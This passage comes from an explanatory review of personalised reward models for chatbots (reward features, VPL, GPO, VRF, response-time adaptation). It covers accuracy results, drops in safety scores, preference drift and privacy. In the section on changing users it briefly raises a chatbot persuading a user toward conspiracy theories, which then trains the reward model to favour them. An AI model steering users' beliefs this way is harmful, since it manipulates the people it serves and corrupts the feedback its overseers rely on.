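where φ_k(x, y) is the answer's score on feature k and w_k(u) is the weight the user gives that feature. If one feature is high for the cautious headache answer, a user who wants caution has a positive weight on it and a user who finds caution irritating has a negative one.

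Training on comparisons from many raters adjusts the features and each rater's weights together, so nobody has to name the features. For a new user, the developer keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights, using logistic regression on that user's comparisons. With 32 features, there are 32 weights to fit, and the fitting can't get stuck in a poor local solution.

The features have to suit people who weren't among the raters, so it matters how many raters there were. Suppose m raters give n labels each. The researchers prove a limit on how far the model's average loss on the training data can be from its average loss on the whole population. The main term of this limit is proportional to

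√((A/n + B) / m),

where A measures how much the loss varies between one person's labels and B how much the average loss varies between people. More labels per rater reduce only the part that contains A. With 10,000 labels and A equal to B, using 1,000 raters who give ten labels each makes the main term about a third as large as using 100 raters who give 100 each.

By this formula, the best plan for learning about new users is to collect one label per rater. That plan is poor for measuring drift, because one label gives almost no information about a rater's weights, and a developer who wants to detect value change needs the same people to label again later.

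To test the method, the researchers invented users who liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length or its number of adverbs. They trained the model on one sample of these users and tested it on 500 others. After ten comparisons from a new user, the model predicted about 70% of that user's choices. Refitting the last layer of an ordinary reward model to the same ten comparisons did not improve its predictions, which suggests that a model trained without rater codes doesn't learn the features on which people differ. Two general chatbots of the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did no better than chance with the ten comparisons in their prompt.

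These users were perfectly consistent, and their preferences were weighted sums of features, as the model assumes. A more realistic test used existing reward models as simulated users and gave the method 50 comparisons from each new user. The method matched or beat an unconditioned model in most cases, but only after the researchers removed every example on which two or fewer of the simulated users disagreed with the majority.

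### A hidden vector inferred from comparisons

Logistic regression is fitted from scratch for each user. A model can also learn from the raters' data how to infer a person's preferences from their comparisons. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called VPL. An encoder network takes a set C of comparisons from one person and returns a probability distribution q(z | C) over a hidden vector z. The reward model r(x, y, z) then takes z as an input.

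For each rater, training encodes some of the rater's labels and uses the result to predict labels from the same rater. The loss is

E_z[−log σ(r(x, y⁺, z) − r(x, y⁻, z))] + KL(q(z | C) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over the encoder's distribution for z. The second term measures how far that distribution is from p(z), a fixed starting distribution shared by everybody. The second term's effect is similar to shrinkage, because the encoder moves a person's distribution away from p(z) only if this improves the predictions enough.

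A distribution also shows how uncertain the model's estimate of a person is. Poddar and colleagues use this uncertainty to choose which pairs to show a new user, so the user answers fewer questions.

The rewards learned by Poddar and colleagues' method can have a much larger range for one user than for another, so a chatbot trained on everyone's rewards would mostly follow the preferences of the users with the largest range. To keep every user's rewards within the same limits, they replace the raw reward with a score based on how often a response would beat others. This score is close to the Borda count and has the same drawback of hiding how much a person cares.

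Group Preference Optimization (GPO), which Dong and colleagues included in their comparison, also learns to infer preferences from examples. It adds a small transformer to a language model. The language model turns each labelled example into a vector, and the transformer uses these vectors as context to predict the preference in a new case. GPO therefore needs no retraining for a new person. Using vectors instead of the full text lets it process many long examples.

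### From three comparisons to a personal reward

Variational Reward Factorization (VRF) combines an encoder with shared features. Lee, Kweon and colleagues developed it in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) because fitting each user's weights separately from few labels is unreliable.

Suppose a new user has compared three pairs of answers. For each pair, a language model turns both answers into vectors, and a small network converts the vectors' average and difference into a mean and a variance. The mean estimates the user's position in a latent space, and the variance measures the uncertainty of that estimate. The real space has 64 dimensions, but this example uses one, in which higher values represent a stronger preference for caution.

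| Comparison | Mean | Variance | Weight (1/variance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Third | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

VRF weights each estimate by one over its variance, so the first comparison counts twice as much as either of the others. The combined mean is (4 × 1.0 + 2 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5)/8 = 0.5, and the combined variance is 1/8.

The next step compares the user with several typical preference styles, which the model learned in training. Each style is also a distribution in the hidden space and has its own reward feature. Suppose there are two, a cautious style at 1 and a direct style at −1, both with the same variance as the user. The squared distances from the user are then 0.25 and 2.25. VRF turns distances into weights that add up to one:

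w_k = exp(−distance_k) / Σ_j exp(−distance_j).

The full formula also divides the distances by an adjustable constant, which is set to 1 here. The user gets a weight of 0.88 on the cautious style and 0.12 on the direct one.

If the cautious style scores the cautious headache answer two points higher than the direct answer, and the direct style scores it two points lower, the user's personal reward gap is 0.88 × 2 − 0.12 × 2 = 1.52 points. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model would give an 82% chance that the user picks the cautious answer. VRF lowers this to 77% because the two styles rank the answers in opposite order and the user has some weight on both. The correction moves the probability toward 50% but never changes which answer the model predicts the user will prefer.

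Finding a user's weights takes 0.6 milliseconds, not counting the time to read the comparisons. Methods that fit each user's weights by gradient steps took 83 to 114 milliseconds. Learning a new user this way therefore requires little computing time.

### How much a few labels help with real people

Lee and colleagues tested several methods on users who were absent from training. The table shows the percentage of these users' choices that each method predicted correctly. The users in the first column are weighted mixtures of existing reward models, while the labels in the other two columns come from people.

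| Method | Simulated users, very diverse | Reddit summaries | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No user information | 90.5 | 60.4 | 60.2 |
| VPL | 86.9 | 56.7 | 58.8 |
| LoRe | 88.6 | 61.0 | 59.7 |
| VRF | 95.1 | 62.4 | 61.6 |

On PRISM, the set of rated chatbot conversations, VRF had about ten comparisons from each of 623 new users. It predicted 1.4 points more of their choices than a model that knew nothing about them. That is a real but small gain, and it is less than a third of the gain for simulated users. (Raj's unconditioned reward model had ordered 68% of PRISM pairs correctly. The pairs were different, but a better general model may be worth more here than knowledge of the user.)

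LoRe has the same architecture as the reward-features model, so its results suggest how well that design works with real people. LoRe did slightly better than the model without user information on Reddit summaries and slightly worse on PRISM.

VPL did worse than using no user information in all three columns, although Poddar and colleagues had reported gains of 10–25% over earlier methods on language tasks. Lee and colleagues point to a known weakness of VPL, that its encoder can return nearly the same distribution for every user when there are few labels. When this happens, the comparisons make the model more complex but give it little information about the user.

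It is also unclear whether VRF's lead comes from what it learned about each person. Its lead over the next best method was largest, 1.9 points on PRISM, when it had only one comparison to learn from. Lee and colleagues credit the shared styles, which let the model infer a person's other preferences from those of other people. But VRF also uses a different training loss, and with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss its accuracy on new PRISM users fell to 58.1%, below that of the model without user information. Lee and colleagues don't report testing VRF with another person's comparisons, which would show how much the user's own labels contribute, much as shuffling groups did for demographic models.

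VRF's clearer advantage is more accurate probabilities. On PRISM, the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual frequency fell from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points. A developer who averages predictions over people needs accurate probabilities even if the predicted winners hardly change.

Lee and colleagues also used the rewards to choose among eight responses for each new PRISM user. GPT-5.1, given the user's profile, compared each method's choice with that of the model without user information, and VRF had the highest win rate. The users didn't judge the responses, so the win rates measure agreement with GPT-5.1's predictions of what each user would like.

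### Are choices between two answers enough?

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) claim in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that a model which sees only a new person's choices can't adapt to an unfamiliar reward function, even with unlimited data and a powerful transformer. This seems to rule out all these methods.

The proof covers a narrower case, in which the features of each answer are known, the reward is a weighted sum of them, and people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. The transformer has one layer and a simplified form of attention. It multiplies each feature difference by the user's choice (+1 or −1), averages the results, and applies a matrix learned in training and fixed afterwards. The theorem is that, for some populations and some sets of answers, this model predicts some people's preferences wrongly no matter how many of their choices it is given.

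An example with one feature shows why. Suppose the feature difference is always 1 and the user's weight is θ. The average of the user's choices is then tanh(θ/2), which is 0.46 for θ = 1 and 0.91 for θ = 3. Tripling the weight only roughly doubles the average, because the average cannot exceed 1. A model that estimates the weight by multiplying the average by a fixed number can therefore be right for only one of these two users. If it is right for the user with θ = 1, it estimates the other user's weight as 1.96 instead of 3, and predicts that this user picks the favoured answer 88% of the time instead of 95%.

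The model still picks the right answer when there is only one feature, but when there are several, strong preferences shrink more than weak ones. This distorts the features' relative weights and can reverse a prediction.

But only one value of θ in this example gives an average of 0.91. Logistic regression undoes the curve, so it can recover that value from choices alone if there are enough labels and the features vary independently. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the reward-features method. It also doesn't cover the encoders of VPL and VRF or GPO's deeper transformer, which aren't limited to a fixed multiplication, though they aren't guaranteed to be right.

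#### Response time as a second signal

Sun and colleagues propose recording how long each choice takes, since people decide faster when they have a strong preference. They use a standard model from psychology in which noisy evidence for one option builds up until it reaches a threshold. In this model, the average choice divided by the average response time equals twice the reward gap. The ratio is 2 for θ = 1 and 6 for θ = 3, so the relationship is a straight line instead of a curve, and a fixed multiplication works for everyone.

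The test used data from 42 people who had chosen between pairs of snacks. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, was given 16 choices from each new person, who was not in the training data, and predicted that person's other choices. Its accuracy was 63.1% from choices alone and 70.5% with response times. With only four choices, accuracy was 58.1% and 60.5% respectively. Even without response times, the model did better than guessing, so in practice it can adapt somewhat to a new person from choices alone.

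Response times could also help with the older problem that a large reward gap may reflect consistency more than strong feeling. But unlike choosing between snacks, which takes seconds, comparing two pages of medical advice takes mostly reading time, so a slow reader would seem to have weak preferences. The theory also averages response times across several people with identical preferences, but a developer learning about one new user has only that person's times. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be hard to collect reliably.

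### What personalisation does to the rest of the model

Most papers on personalised reward models test whether the model predicts each person's choices. Dong and colleagues also tested for other effects of personalisation. They compared eight methods, including an unconditioned reward model, a separate model for each rater, rater codes in the prompt, Personalized RM with its learned vectors, VPL and GPO. Another method retrieves the user's three most relevant past comparisons and shows them to a language model.

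They used three datasets, two of them synthetic:

| Dataset | Raters | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs on which at least 30% of raters opposed the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS (synthetic) | 6 | 100% | 98% |
| Personal-LLM (synthetic) | 8 | 87% | 16% |
| Reddit summaries (human) | 5 | 49% | 27% |

When raters disagreed sharply, accuracy differed by up to 36% between methods. Personalized RM predicted known raters best on all three datasets, by up to 6% over separate models. The human data left little room for improvement, since each of the five raters agreed with the majority on 81–87% of pairs.

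Dong and colleagues tested methods on new users with 30, 100 and 300 comparisons per person. Methods trained to adapt, such as GPO, did better than those that look up known raters. In the paper's summary, separate models and Personalized RM protect raters with minority views but can't adapt to new users, while VPL can adapt but doesn't protect those raters. GPO doesn't protect them either. Methods that can adapt to new users may therefore help those with unusual tastes the least.

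The most serious finding is that personalisation lowered scores on RewardBench's safety and reasoning tests by 20% in the worst case. RewardBench tests whether a reward model recognises good chat responses, correct reasoning and safe behaviour. The summary marks four designs as failing to preserve general abilities: separate models, Personalized RM, VPL and GPO.

A lower score on chat style could mean that the model had learned an unusual taste. But an unusual taste doesn't justify a lower score on reasoning, where one answer is correct, or on safety, where the user's taste shouldn't decide. These lower scores may have the same cause as the empty summaries that Li and colleagues got, which is that labels from fewer people do less to offset an extreme taste. For example, a model that has learned that a user always wants more information may also prefer the more informative answer when the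 user asks how to make a weapon.

The reward-features design offers a possible safeguard. The paper notes that a developer can add hand-made features for agreed standards such as safety and factual accuracy. The developer could then fix the weights on these features for everyone and let a user's comparisons change only the other weights. The learned features could still reward unsafe answers strongly enough to outweigh the fixed ones, so the developer would have to test safety for many kinds of user, including those with extreme preferences.

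### When the new user changes

A reward model that learns a user's preferences from a few labels can track changes in them without a date input or retraining. If a user who preferred cautious medical advice in January prefers direct advice in December, the developer can replace the January comparisons with new ones, and the model infers different preferences. A change of raters at the labelling contractor doesn't affect this user's inferred preferences unless the developer retrains the shared part of the model.

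The developer has to remove the old comparisons because VRF's formula ignores their order, and its combined variance shrinks with every comparison, even one that contradicts the others. Suppose ten comparisons from January have a mean of 1, ten from December have a mean of −1, and each has a variance of 1. The combined mean is 0 and the combined variance is 0.05, which indicates high confidence that the user has no preference between caution and directness. That was never true. With only the December comparisons, the mean is −1 and the variance is 0.1. The developer could also give comparisons gradually less weight as they age, but a user who has given only 20 labels can't spare many of them. Lee and colleagues leave changing preferences to future work.

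A limit that is harder to overcome is that the features, styles and encoder all come from the original raters. In the reward-features model, two answers with identical feature scores get the same reward whatever the user's weights are. If people start to care about something the training raters ignored, such as whether an answer admits that a chatbot wrote it, no number of new comparisons can make the model reward it. The developer has to collect labels from people who care about it and retrain the model.

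In Sun and colleagues' simulation, GPT-2 predicted 92.5% of choices by new people from the population it had trained on, but only 69.4% by people from a different population. Adding response times raised accuracy for the different population to 87.5% and lowered it for the original one to 90.5%. The simulated people followed the psychological model exactly, so response times would probably help less with real changes in values.

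Following each user's latest choices also brings back the problem that the chatbot can influence those choices. If the chatbot persuaded Bob to like conspiracy theories, his new comparisons will teach the reward model to favour them, and sooner than yearly retraining would.

### What users and raters have to give

The reward-features model adapted well to simulated users with 30 comparisons each. At a minute per comparison, a real user would spend half an hour labelling before getting any benefit. PRISM participants, who were paid, averaged fewer than six conversations each. Until users provide enough comparisons, they get the averaged model, with whatever mix of raters the developer chose, and those who never label anything keep it permanently. If people with strong or unusual preferences are also the least willing to answer questions, personalisation will miss many of those it could help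 most.

Choosing informative pairs, as VPL can, shortens the labeling process. A developer could instead collect comparisons during normal use by occasionally showing the user two answers. This spreads out the effort, but the system then keeps a record of what the user asked and preferred.

The methods need little personal information. VPL's data must show which comparisons came from the same person, but not who that person is. The reward-features model needs only a code for each rater, and fitting a new user's weights is simple enough to do on the user's own device, so the comparisons can stay there. However, if the chatbot runs on the developer's servers, the weights, which describe the user's tastes, have to be sent there.

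Even without a name attached, a few choices between answers about abortion, debt or depression could reveal a lot about someone's politics or health, and the hidden vector may preserve that information. Dong and colleagues mention that researchers have built preference datasets from Reddit and Twitter posts but can't publish the datasets for privacy reasons.

Raters face a similar risk, and the records that help to separate value change from population change make it worse. A rater's code is anonymous only if the rest of the record doesn't identify them. In one dataset that Orlikowski and colleagues used, four demographic attributes were enough to single out one man. A developer who also stores the date of every label, the hours each rater worked and their answers to the same questions over several years has a much more detailed profile. Keeping the codes separate from the demographic forms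 and publishing only groups with many raters would reduce the risk, but would also make it harder for outside researchers to check whose preferences had changed.
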